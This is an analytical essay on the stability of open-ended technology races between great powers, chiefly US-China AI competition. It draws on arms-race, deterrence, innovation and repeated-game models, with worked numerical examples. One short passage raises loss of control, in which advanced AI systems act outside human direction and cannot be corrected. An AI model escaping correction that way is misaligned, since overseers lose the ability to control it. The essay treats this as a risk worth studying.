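# Can a long technology race between great powers be stable?

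## What an open-ended technology race is, and three meanings of stability

In an arms race, two states or alliances build up military strength in response to each other. In the best-known cases, they competed over numbers of battleships, soldiers or nuclear warheads. In a technology race, the two sides try to field better equipment. Where the technology also has civilian uses, as artificial intelligence (AI) does, private companies do much of the work. Such a race can go on for decades without either side clearly winning. The main current example is the competition between the United States and China over AI.

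Two states can end up in a race like this even if neither wants anything the other has. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival British and Russian railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If both built, the two lines would cancel out and Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". The memorandum recommended building, but Jervis points out that it omits the case in which neither side builds.

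How likely the two sides are to hold back depends partly on how each ranks those four outcomes. In an assurance game (also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma), each side prefers mutual restraint, followed by racing alone, a mutual race, and holding back alone. Each will therefore hold back if it expects the other to, and race if it does not. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to race alone. It does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Mistrust therefore causes the race in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, even governments that understand each other perfectly will race.

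### Races with and without a finish line

An arms race is competitive arming in which each side's effort responds to the other's and exceeds its normal rate. Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958) reserves the term for competitive peacetime increases that come from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". It excludes the US naval expansion of the 1880s and 1890s because the United States apparently built without regard to what any other power was doing. A state that sets a fixed target and sticks to it whatever its neighbours do is not racing either. Later scholars added the requirement that arming exceed its normal rate, since most armed forces modernise all the time.

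That definition does not require an end point. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, contrast AI with the space race, whose end point was planting a flag on the Moon. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", likens the two, but Arbel and Tokson think the comparison fails because AI knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and did not publish its methods. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that worked in the same general way. They argue that a lasting victory would require conquering the rival, destroying its capacity for AI research, or threatening it with annihilation.

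They grant some exceptions. Leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and unwritten know-how. An AI system able to improve itself might also compound an advantage so fast that the follower never catches up. Arbel and Tokson reply that this would require exponential returns, and that diminishing returns are the norm in technology. Their expectation is reasonable but unproven. If it is wrong, the competition has a finish line, and lessons from past long races apply only until someone reaches it.

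### Quantity and quality

Huntington also separates races in quantity from races in quality. In a race in quantity, each side adds more of what it already has, as France and Germany did with soldiers and reservists between 1871 and 1914. In a race in quality, each side replaces its existing weapons with better ones.

Races in quantity and races in quality differ in how long a lead lasts. A lead in numbers takes money and time to build, and the state that has it rarely loses it, while a lead in quality disappears with the next invention. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing ships of the line to France's 45. The French concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam ships of the line. Huntington compares a race in quantity to a marathon and a race in quality to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. He doubts that anyone stays ahead for long even within a single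 dash. Separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to reach the same answer at about the same time, and the other side learns of a new weapon during the years it takes to get from design to mass production. Races in quality therefore push the rivals towards equality and are "always beginning, never ending". He concluded that they are less likely to end in war, a claim that later statistical work can test.

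Huntington also expected races in quality to be cheaper than races in quantity. A race in quantity moves resources from civilian to military use year after year, and governments have to stir up the public to keep it going. A race in quality mostly moves resources within the military budget, from old weapons to new. The main question is "How much?" in the first kind of race and "How soon?" in the second. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships. It fell again from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, a period in which the *Dreadnought* made all earlier battleships obsolete. The end date of the second series is convenient for his argument, because in 1909, as Huntington himself reports, Britain authorised four extra dreadnoughts on a mistaken suspicion about German building. Costs also stay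 down only if the new weapons replace the old, and they rise when a state tries to keep both.

AI has features of both kinds of race. Better methods spread quickly, as in a race in quality, but they run on chips and data centres, which a richer state can buy in larger numbers.

### The security dilemma

The predicament in the railway memorandum is an example of the security dilemma, John Herz's 1950 term for a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Jervis observes that a householder who puts bars on the windows worries nobody except criminals. States seldom have such a harmless way to protect themselves. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior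 German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Grey was right about that, but he overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the British navy.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. The second is whether a state can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Combining the two conditions gives four cases.

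| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | The worst case: states that want only safety must arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but a state can protect itself without gravely endangering others |
| **They look different** | Preparations for attack are visible, though an attack may still succeed | The safest case: states can arm for defence and alarm nobody |

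Leaders' beliefs about these conditions can matter more than the facts. Before 1914, most European decision-makers thought the next war would be quick and would favour the attacker. They acted on that belief before trenches and machine guns proved it wrong. Critics of the theory argue that most weapons can be used for both attack and defence, so a worried government can learn very little from the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. The distinction is hard to apply to general-purpose software, since the same techniques can schedule the delivery of spare parts or pick targets.

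### States that want safety and states that want more

Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) takes up Jervis's puzzle of how states with compatible goals "still end up in competition and at war". Answering it requires distinguishing states by their motives, as Glaser does with "greedy" and "not-greedy" states. Andrew Kydd, who models mistrust between governments, has also developed this distinction. A not-greedy, or security-seeking, state arms only to protect what it has, while a greedy, or expansionist, state arms to gain something from others. When two security-seeking states race, they do so out of necessity rather than ambition.

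Two states that wanted only security would have far less reason to race if each could tell what the other wanted. Usually they cannot, because security-seeking and expansionist states buy similar weapons and may even behave alike in war. In 1799 the French government sought no new conquests, but it went on the offensive because it believed that only quick victories would make its enemies leave France in peace. Its motive made little difference to France's neighbours. Historians still argue over whether Germany went to war in 1914 to become a world power or to avoid losing its position. Jervis thinks the question is partly misleading, because attackers seemed to have the advantage and so war looked like the best route to either goal.

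Even with good information about a rival's current government, a state could not be sure how later governments would act, because no government can bind its successors. The information is also usually not good. Huntington notes that in 1914 German estimates gave the French army 121,000 more men than the German army, while French estimates gave the German army 134,000 more than the French, even though soldiers can be counted. A government that mistakes an expansionist rival for a security-seeking one invites exploitation by showing restraint, and a government that makes the opposite mistake starts an unnecessary race by arming.

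### Three meanings of stability

People who ask whether a race is stable may have quite different things in mind.

Arms-race stability means that the effort on both sides settles at some level. Jervis ties it to how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If fifty cents is enough and one side adds $100 million, the other responds with $50 million, the first responds to that with $25 million, and the build-up dies away. If offsetting each dollar takes $1.20, the build-up grows with every round. In a race to improve the quality of weapons, effort can level off in this way while the weapons keep changing.

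Crisis stability means that, even in a crisis, neither side would do better to attack first with the forces it already has than to wait. A related danger is preventive attack, in which a state attacks now because it sees the balance moving against it and expects to be weaker later. A state can be tempted to do this even when there is no crisis.

Domestic sustainability means that taxpayers, voters and investors on both sides keep paying for the competition. This depends on institutions as well as public opinion. In the United States, a procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority, so a military build-up may need less agreement between the parties.

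Rivals can have crisis stability without arms-race stability, as the British and German navies did before the First World War. The two countries raced to build battleships from 1898 to 1912, each responding to the other's programme, so there was little arms-race stability for much of that time. Yet when war came, each fleet prepared to defend itself, because submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made an attack on the enemy's harbours hopeless. This crisis stability at sea did not help on land, where both sides believed that whoever moved first could wreck the other's mobilisation.

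All three meanings leave out loss of control, a hazard that AI adds, in which advanced AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct them. Two governments could spend at a steady rate, with public support and no wish to strike first, and still lose control of their AI systems if each skipped safety work to keep up with the other.

### Is the competition over AI an arms race at all?

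Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that competition in AI is not an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormal growth in both rivals' military spending, meaning more than 10 per cent a year in real terms when 4 to 5 per cent is normal. Scharre compared this with an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. He added that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that most private investment in it is unrelated to weapons. He preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, which he still considered dangerous because militaries might field untested systems in order to be first.

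The spending argument is weaker than it looks. Wallace's test concerns the growth of whole military budgets, and $5 billion is too small a part of one to register. Had the Pentagon tripled that sum in a single year, its total budget would have grown by about 1.4 per cent. The test detects races in quantity, so it would miss a race in quality of the sort Huntington described, in which total spending may even fall. The 2020 figure is also not evidence about 2026, and Scharre limited his claim to "at present". The argument is still right that anyone who calls the competition an arms race in the strict sense has to show unusual growth in effort on both sides, and show that each is responding to the other.

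The sceptics have a better case on that second point. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* describes a for-profit industry whose leading companies "are not building weapons". American and Chinese companies would presumably spend much of the same money on AI even if their governments were not rivals, and that spending is not arms racing. But commercial and military AI have become harder to separate. Johannes Späth's *The Great AI Game* (2026) reports that American planners preparing the opening strikes on Iran in February 2026 used a targeting system that ran partly on Anthropic's commercial model Claude, and that the system helped them select over 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

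Späth describes two contests, though his subtitle, "The Race That Isn't One", suggests that he agrees with Scharre. He argues that most countries can get AI that is good enough without building the most advanced models themselves, but he calls the competition between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post". That is hard to reconcile with his finding that freely available models have kept closing the gap to the most advanced ones within months. His case for a decisive lead is stronger for chips and computing power, where a few suppliers control what everyone else needs.

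The security dilemma can arise whether or not these questions are settled. Arbel and Tokson, who reject the word "race", warn that talking about a race can create the rivalry it describes, because each country's investment then looks to the other like hostile preparation. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins". A planner in Beijing who reads that and then sees a new American data centre has little reason to ask whether its owners built it for profit.

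## Models of arming year after year

If Beijing answers an American data centre with one of its own, Washington may answer that in turn. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began to describe such back-and-forth in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model has one equation for each of two countries, A and B:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is A's level of arms, y is B's, and dx/dt is the rate at which A's level changes. A arms faster the more arms B has (the reaction term, ky) and slower as the burden of its own arms grows (the fatigue term, −ax). The constant g, which Richardson called grievance, stands for whatever makes A arm regardless of how much B has. The corresponding constants for B are l, b and h.

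### When Richardson's race settles

Both sides' arms levels stop changing when x = (ky + g)/a and y = (lx + h)/b. On a graph, these equations are two straight lines. As Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, the lines cross once unless ab = kl, in which case they are parallel. The race can settle only at the crossing point, and whether it does depends on what happens after a disturbance.

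Suppose A goes one unit above its level at the crossing point. B then wants l/b extra units, and A wants k/a units for each of those, or kl/(ab) units in total. If that is less than one, each round is smaller than the last and the race settles, so the condition for stability is ab > kl. In Jervis's fifty-cent example, k/a = l/b = 0.5.

Calculus gives the same condition. Let u and v be the distances of x and y from the crossing point. Then du/dt = kv − au and dv/dt = lu − bv, and the solutions grow or shrink in proportion to e^(λt), where λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. The two values of λ have a negative sum, −(a + b), and their product is ab − kl. Both values of λ are negative, and every disturbance dies away, only if ab is greater than kl.

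If the two countries are identical, the condition becomes a > k, and arms settle at g/(a − k). The table shows the results for a = 1 and g = 20 when both sides start with no arms.

| Reaction (k) | Arms on each side |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | Settle at 50, reaching 43 after five years |
| 0.8 | Settle at 100 |
| 0.95 | Settle at 400 |
| 1.1 | Never settle: about 340 after ten years, 1,280 after twenty |

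Read loosely, k measures necessity and g measures ambition. Doubling g from 20 to 40 doubles the level at which arms settle, but they still settle, however large g is, if k is below a. With no grievance on either side, arms halve every 1.7 years towards zero if k = 0.6, but grow without limit if k = 1.1 and either side starts with any weapons. Two security-seeking states can therefore have a worse race than two expansionist ones, if they react strongly enough. One state's ambition also raises the other's arms. With k = l = 0.6 and a grievance of 20 on A's side only, A settles at 31 and B at 19.

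The letters match the motives only roughly. A state may arm regardless of its rival because its arms makers have influence rather than because it is ambitious, and an expansionist state also reacts to the weapons its victims buy.

Whether a race levels off depends on fatigue as much as on reaction. If fatigue (a) falls from 1 to 0.5 while reaction (k) stays at 0.6, a race that would have levelled off grows without limit, although neither side has become more hostile. Rapid economic growth or an inflow of private money could lower fatigue in this way. Adding a third country can also destabilize a stable pair. Suppose three identical states, each with fatigue of 1, react to each of the others with k = 0.6. A race between any two of them would level off, but with all three, each state's combined reaction is 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue, so the race grows without limit.

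### How well the equations fit

Richardson tested his model on military spending from 1908 to 1914 by the two alliances that fought the First World War. Spending grew exponentially, as the model predicts when kl is greater than ab, and he counted this in the model's favour. As Smith explains, this support is weak because spending would also grow exponentially if pressures inside each country pushed it up, or if both sides were arming against somebody else. Richardson himself noted that other conflicts had begun without an arms race beforehand.

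Later researchers tried to estimate k and l by checking whether one country's arms help to predict its rival's. They had to choose whether to count money or warheads, which exchange rate to use, how many years a reaction takes, and which other influences to control for. The results depend on these choices, so a researcher who tries enough combinations can find one that confirms what they already believed. Surveys of this work, including one by Smith and J. Paul Dunne in 2007, mostly found little evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. The evidence for India and Pakistan looked more promising. From 1962 to 1997, each country's spending seemed to respond to the other's, but the pattern then broke down, at about the time both became nuclear powers.

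Rivals may still react to each other despite this poor record. A state's military capability can change while its spending stays flat, as it did when the British navy switched to ironclads. The two sides may also be buying different things. Smith's example is the contest between the designers of castles and the builders of siege trains. Counting the same item on both sides would have missed that race. But Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, concludes from the histories of individual weapons that the whole action-reaction scheme is "highly dubious, if not completely false". He thinks that armaments policy mostly follows its own domestic logic. If he is right, Richardson's k is close to zero, and a state that slowed down would get little restraint from its rival in return.

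Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator objected in 1999 that Richardson had implicitly assumed constant or declining returns, so that an extra unit of arms never counts for more than the one before it. New military technologies may bring increasing returns. Software is a plausible example, because it costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy. With increasing returns, a race could settle at any of several levels, and arms control might move both sides from a high one to a low one.

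### Arming just enough to deter

In Richardson's model, countries follow a rule instead of making choices. He described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993) models two states that think ahead. In each period, each state divides its resources between armed forces and the things it values for their own sake, then decides whether to attack. The model has no final period. Arms are valuable only for deterring an attack or winning a war. A state that wins a war takes the loser's resources and no longer needs to arm.

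Powell proved that, under certain conditions, there is an equilibrium in which neither state ever attacks. In the peaceful outcome that is best for both states, each spends just enough to make attacking it unprofitable. A race of this kind is stable, but both states have to keep spending at that level forever.

A simplified example shows when such a peace fails. Suppose two states each have resources of 100 a year and an even chance of winning a war, which would permanently destroy 30 per cent of their combined resources. The winner would take the remaining 140 a year and no longer need an army, so war is worth 70 a year to each state on average. If each must spend 20 a year to deter the other, peace is worth 80 and both will keep it. If deterrence takes 40, peace is worth only 60, and either state can expect to do better by attacking. With even odds, peace lasts as long as deterrence takes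 a smaller share of each state's resources than war would destroy.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that a state may go to war, even without a misunderstanding or sudden crisis, because deterring an attack would be a greater burden than trying to eliminate the threat. Giving more weight to the future can make war more likely, because a war does most of its damage early while the saving on arms lasts for ever. In repeated games of restraint, by contrast, such patience usually helps to sustain restraint. Nuclear weapons make attacking less attractive. When a war would destroy nearly everything, almost any defence budget is a smaller loss, which may help to explain why the Soviet Union carried a heavy defence burden for decades without attacking.

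Powell also explains preventive attack in a way that is more relevant to races in quality. Large, rapid shifts in power can cause war because the rising state cannot commit to keeping its promises. Suppose A could expect to get 40 of a disputed 100 by fighting today, after its own losses, but only 10 once B has deployed a new weapon. B would promise A a permanent share of 40 to avoid war, but A knows that once the weapon is deployed, B could cut that share to 10 without fear of attack. Unless B can hand over enough beforehand, A does better to attack now. A race that moves in small steps gives neither side this reason to fight.

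### The costs of anarchy

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) describes two states that, as in Powell's model, choose in successive periods how much to arm and whether to attack. Here their arms also give them weight in disputes they settle without fighting, as a bigger navy might in an argument over fishing grounds. Both states would gain by agreeing to compete less over such issues, but they can cut their arms only so far before one of them becomes an easy target. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint.

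The constraint becomes harder to meet as states arm. In the example above, a state that spends 20 on arms gets 80 from peace. If it raises its spending to 25, it gets only 75 from peace, while its chance of winning a war goes up. It now has more reason to attack, so its rival must spend more to deter it. That spending lowers the value of peace to the rival and makes the rival harder to deter too.

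The states in Fearon's model know each other's aims and arm anyway, because each would take the other's territory if that were easy enough. The usual account of the security dilemma rests instead on uncertainty about aims. If Fearon is right, better communication and inspection would remove only part of the cost of a long race. In a correction to his article, he adds that when one state comes to value territory more, the other tends to arm more, provided the two compete over issues and choose their arms at the same time. This agrees with Richardson's equations, in which one state's grievance raises the other's level of arms.

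These costs depend partly on whether offence or defence has the advantage. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) model two states that choose their arms and decide whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a small force is then enough to deter. As the advantage shifts to offence, their welfare falls at first but starts to recover beyond some point. A technology that helps attackers a little could therefore do more harm than one that helps them a lot. This challenges Jervis's argument, which suggests that the costs rise steadily as attacking gets easier. Welfare here counts both spending on arms and losses from fighting, so the result does not mean that strong offence keeps the peace.

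### More weapons and less risk of war

Intriligator and Brito had earlier argued, in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (1984), that nuclear rivals with many missiles each can be safer than rivals with few. They reasoned that a government will not attack if it expects enough enemy missiles to survive and hit back. A simplified version of their model shows how the number of missiles affects the decision to attack.

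Suppose 100 surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack, and each missile fired in a surprise attack destroys half an enemy missile on average. If both sides have 120, either can strike first and face only 60 in return. If both have 200, 100 would survive a strike, so neither side will attack. Under these assumptions, an arms race from low numbers to 200 is dangerous along the way but can leave both states at less risk of war, and disarming below 200 can raise that risk again.

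Better technology can eliminate the safe region. If each attacking missile destroys 0.8 of an enemy missile on average, each side needs 500 missiles for both to be safe. If each destroys one or more, as a missile with several accurate warheads might, no number of missiles makes both sides safe. Any technique for finding hidden launchers or submarines also shrinks the safe region.

The number of enemy missiles that each attacking missile destroys also determines whether the build-up settles. If each destroys half a missile on average, B must add 50 missiles to keep its deterrent for every 100 that A adds, so the reactions shrink and die away. If each destroys more than one, every round of building is larger than the last. In this simple case, crisis stability and arms-race stability therefore fail together, which they did not do in the naval race before 1914.

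The argument leaves out accidents, false alarms and unauthorised launches, and more missiles on alert create more opportunities for all of them. It also depends on a threat to retaliate with weapons that survive an attack. It is unclear whether advanced AI offers any equivalent of a surviving missile, so the case for larger arsenals does not automatically apply to AI.

### Who tries hardest in a race in quality

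In a race in quality, the important measure is how many steps one side is ahead of the other. Economists developed models of such races to study companies that compete through research. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers modeled two rivals that spend on research to make the next step forward more likely, but never certain. In one version, a tug of war, the prize goes to whoever first gets a set number of steps ahead. Harris and Vickers found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap narrows.

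In a small example of this pattern, the first rival to get three steps ahead wins a prize worth 201. Each side's effort is the expected number of steps it takes per period, and the cost of that effort is half the effort squared. Neither side discounts the future. In equilibrium, each side's effort equals the value to it of the next step, and solving for those values gives the following efforts.

| Position | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Both together |
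|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| One step apart | 64 | 32 | 96 |
| Two steps apart | 32 | 8 | 40 |

A follower two steps behind makes almost no effort, because one more step would still leave it behind and the leader may win before it can take another. The leader then reduces its effort too, because its rival is not close. The follower keeps trying at all only because progress depends partly on chance. In models where effort produces progress with certainty, even a small lead can make the rival quit at once, since the leader can match whatever it does. When the rivals are level, each one's position is worth only 41, so together they can expect to spend well over half of the prize on winning it.

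In a tug of war, the follower gives up because the race has a finish line and it can lose for good. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), by Philippe Aghion, Harris, Peter Howitt and Vickers, models a race with no finish line. Two companies in each industry keep innovating for ever, and a company that is behind must draw level before it can overtake. Companies that are level have a strong reason to innovate, because a single step ahead frees a company from costly competition with an equal. Fiercer competition strengthens that motive, but it also discourages the company that is behind, because catching up would only bring it into that competition.

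States may value being ahead, level or behind differently from companies. In a simplified version of the model, a follower can copy the leader's old technology for free, so a lead never exceeds one step and the leader makes no effort. Let r be the harm of dropping from level to behind, divided by the benefit of moving from level to ahead. If neither side discounts the future and effort again reduces a state's payoff by half the square of the effort, a state that is behind tries √(2 + r) − 1 times as hard as one that is level. When r = 1 it tries 73 per cent as hard, when r = 2 equally hard, and when r = 4 about 45 per cent harder. If r is close to zero for a company, it tries only about 41 per cent as hard when behind as when level.

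A state that fears falling behind more than it wants to lead keeps racing in the position where a company would ease off. It gives up only if staying in the race has a large fixed cost, such as building a new generation of chip factories, that exceeds the value of catching up. An open-ended race between two such states can therefore stay close for a long time.

In the same simplified version, when two states are level, how hard they try depends only on what a lead is worth to them. If it is worth nothing, both stand still, however much they fear falling behind. In Richardson's equations, by contrast, fear alone is enough to cause a runaway race when k is above a. The results differ because states in the innovation model look ahead and know what the other wants, so each can see that its rival has no reason to move. A government that cannot rule out an expansionist rival cannot be sure of this.

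Leaks like the one that followed OpenAI's o1 make a technology less worth racing over, but they also keep the rivals close, which can speed up progress. In Aghion and his co-authors' model, a little imitation usually speeds up progress in the economy as a whole, and a great deal slows it down. In the simplified version, take r = 1 and suppose copying alone would close a gap at about a third of the rate at which each rival innovated when level without copying. Level rivals now try about 30 per cent less hard, because a lead doesn't last as long. But copying makes them level 39 per cent of the time instead of 27, which is when they push the technology forward. Overall, the technology advances slightly faster than it would without copying.

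*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker and a defender of computer systems who both invest in AI. The attacker's investment strengthens its attacks and also makes the defender's tools less effective, so the more tools the defender has installed, the more the attacker gains by learning to beat them. Even so, Bono finds that both sides' investment converges on a single steady level from any starting point, as long as the attacker's investment does not reduce the tools' effectiveness too steeply. The attacker gives up when this effect is slight, but when it is strong and still within that limit, both sides keep investing heavily, which Bono calls a "costly steady state".

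Bono's convergence result has two weaknesses. To show that there is only one steady level, he assumes that the attacker anticipates the defender's response, but when he describes how the two sides adjust, he assumes that each responds only to what the other is doing now. He also treats one side as the attacker and the other as the defender, though rival states are usually both.

### What the models assume about governments

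| Model | How each side decides | What it knows about the other |
|---|---|---|
| Action and reaction | By a fixed rule, without looking ahead | Its current arms |
| Guns and butter, including the costs of anarchy | By weighing consumption now and later against the chance of conquest | Its resources, arms and aims |
| Nuclear deterrence | By asking whether it could bear the retaliation | How many missiles it has and how much damage it would accept |
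| Step-by-step innovation | By weighing the cost of research against the value of the next step | The size of the gap and what each position is worth to it |

All of these models except Richardson's assume that governments have good information and calculate well. In 1914, French and German planners disagreed about whose army was larger, and steps in AI research are harder to count than soldiers. Researchers have also tested the rational models less than Richardson's. Smith notes that game-theoretic work on arms races tends to use historical examples to illustrate its mathematics rather than to test it. The results show what could happen if the assumptions held, but nobody has measured how often they do.

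All of the models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Taxpayers appear in Richardson's equations only as fatigue and in Powell's model only as consumption that the state gives up. Neither model includes voting, lobbying or the sale of shares. In a list that Smith cites, Nils Petter Gleditsch gives reaction to a rival as just one reason why states arm, alongside domestic interest groups, authoritarian rule, leadership of an alliance and the momentum of technology. The assumption of a single decision-maker fits AI especially poorly, because American companies compete with one another as well as with Chinese ones. If they are mainly reacting to rivals in California, a slowdown in China would do little to slow them.

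## Games about when slowing down is rational

Suppose, for simplicity, that each government could slow its own companies. We can then assign a payoff to each of the four possible outcomes, from mutual restraint to a mutual race, and calculate how patient or how trusting a government would have to be to gain from slowing down.

### A single round

The usual payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are 5 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

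| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing either way. B's position is the same, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Promises don't help, because each side would do best to break its own promise even if it believed the other's.

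All this holds only if racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint. Leaks make a lead less valuable, and so would a risk that racing ends in an AI catastrophe for everyone. If racing alone were worth less than 3, the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

### Year after year

Now suppose the two sides play every year and no year is known to be the last. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. Each side holds back until it catches the other racing, then races forever.

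A side that keeps holding back gets 3 a year, worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A side that cheats gets 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A government that gives next year at least half the weight of this year has no reason to cheat.

That calculation assumes that the other side notices cheating after one year. If cheating stays hidden for n years, the cheater collects 5 a year until the punishment starts, and the condition becomes dⁿ ≥ 0.5. With d = 0.9, d⁶ is 0.53 and d⁷ is 0.48, so restraint is still rational if cheating would stay hidden for six years, but not if it would stay hidden for seven.

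| Discount factor (d) | Longest hidden cheating that restraint survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year |
| 0.8 | 3 years |
| 0.9 | 6 years |
| 0.95 | 13 years |

The six-year figure is high partly because of the assumption that a secret lead is worth the same in its fifth year as in its first. If the cheater's payoff instead rises by 1 each year as its lead grows, from 5 to 6 to 7 and so on, restraint with d = 0.9 survives four years of hidden cheating but not five.

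The punishment does not always have to last forever. If d = 0.9 and the other side discovers cheating after one year, two years of racing in response are enough to deter it. If the cheating stays hidden for six years, deterring it takes 21 years of racing. A threat to race for that long is hard to believe, since both sides would gain by ending the race early.

Someone also has to carry out the threat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, objects that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the agreement. In the repeated game, a delay in responding to cheating does the same harm as a delay in detecting it. When d = 0.9, the two delays can total at most six years if the threat is to deter cheating, so three years to detect it and four to respond would be too long. The objection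 is weaker when the response is simply to speed up one's own research, which a government can do without accusing anyone.

Even when d is high enough, restraint is only one possible outcome. If each side expects the other to race every year, each does best to race every year too. Unlike Fearon's model, the repeated game doesn't let the sides accumulate arms or attack each other.

### When one side might win for good

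A cheater that wins decisively never faces the punishment. Suppose that a year of racing alone brings a chance p of a lasting victory worth 20 a year, and that otherwise the rival notices and both race from then on. With a discount factor of d = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 in total and cheating is worth 14 + 171p, so cheating is the better choice once p is above about 9 per cent. More patience raises this threshold only slightly, to 10.5 per cent when d is close to 1, because a patient government also gives more weight to the victory.

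A known end date is just as damaging. If both sides know that the race will end in 2040, neither has any reason to hold back that year, since the other could not respond later. Both will therefore race in 2040 whatever happens in 2039, so neither has a reason to hold back in 2039 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the present.

An uncertain ending does less harm, but it still lowers d, which combines a government's patience with the chance that the race will still be going next year. If a government's patience alone would make d equal to 0.95, but it sees a 20 per cent chance each year that the race will end, d falls to 0.76 and restraint survives only two years of hidden cheating, down from thirteen. If it sees a 50 per cent chance, d falls to 0.475 and restraint fails even when cheating is discovered after one year.

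A government convinced that AI will produce a winner within two or three years has reason to race, even if it is wrong. If both governments accepted Arbel and Tokson's argument that the AI race has no finish line, restraint would be easier to sustain, because each would expect to live with the consequences of cheating for decades.

### How much trust restraint takes

In an assurance game, a government will hold back without the threat of punishment if it thinks the other side is likely enough to do the same. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a mutual race at 2 and holding back alone at 0. If government A thinks government B will hold back with probability p, A expects 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Holding back is at least as good as racing only if p is at least two thirds.

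That threshold depends heavily on how bad falling behind would be. If holding back alone is worth −4, A needs to be 86 per cent confident. If it is worth 1, perhaps because A could catch up quickly, 50 per cent is enough. A government can therefore make its own restraint less risky by keeping the ability to restart quickly, even if it learns nothing new about its rival.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose each government chooses between racing every year and holding back until it catches the other racing. With the earlier payoffs, d = 0.9 and cheating visible after a year, each government gets 30 over the whole race if both hold back and 10 if both race. If only one races from the start, it gets 14 and its rival gets 9. Holding back therefore loses 1 if the rival races and gains 16 if the rival also holds back, so a government should hold back if it sees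 even a 6 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. If cheating stays hidden for six years, the cheater gets 28.7 and its rival only 5.3. The required confidence then rises to 79 per cent, because slow detection increases both the temptation to cheat and the harm from trusting a cheater.

### How small doubts spread

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows why a confidence of two thirds may be hard to reach even if nearly every government prefers mutual restraint. In the model, two governments simultaneously decide whether to build a new weapon. Each knows how large the financial, political and moral drawbacks of building are for itself, but not for the other. For a few governments, the drawbacks are so small that they will build regardless. Others would prefer mutual restraint, but their drawbacks are small enough that a slight risk of facing one of those few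 makes them build too. Their decision raises the risk for governments with slightly larger drawbacks, which then also build, and so on.

For example, suppose that the cost of building a weapon is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across governments, being the only side without it brings a loss of 12, and being the only side with it brings a gain of 0.1. Only 1 per cent of governments would build regardless of what the other side did. Once governments allow for that 1 per cent, 2.2 per cent want to build, and once they allow for those, 3.6 per cent do. After ten steps of this reasoning the share is 30 per cent, and after seventeen it is everyone. An arms race is then certain, although 99 per cent of governments would have preferred mutual restraint.

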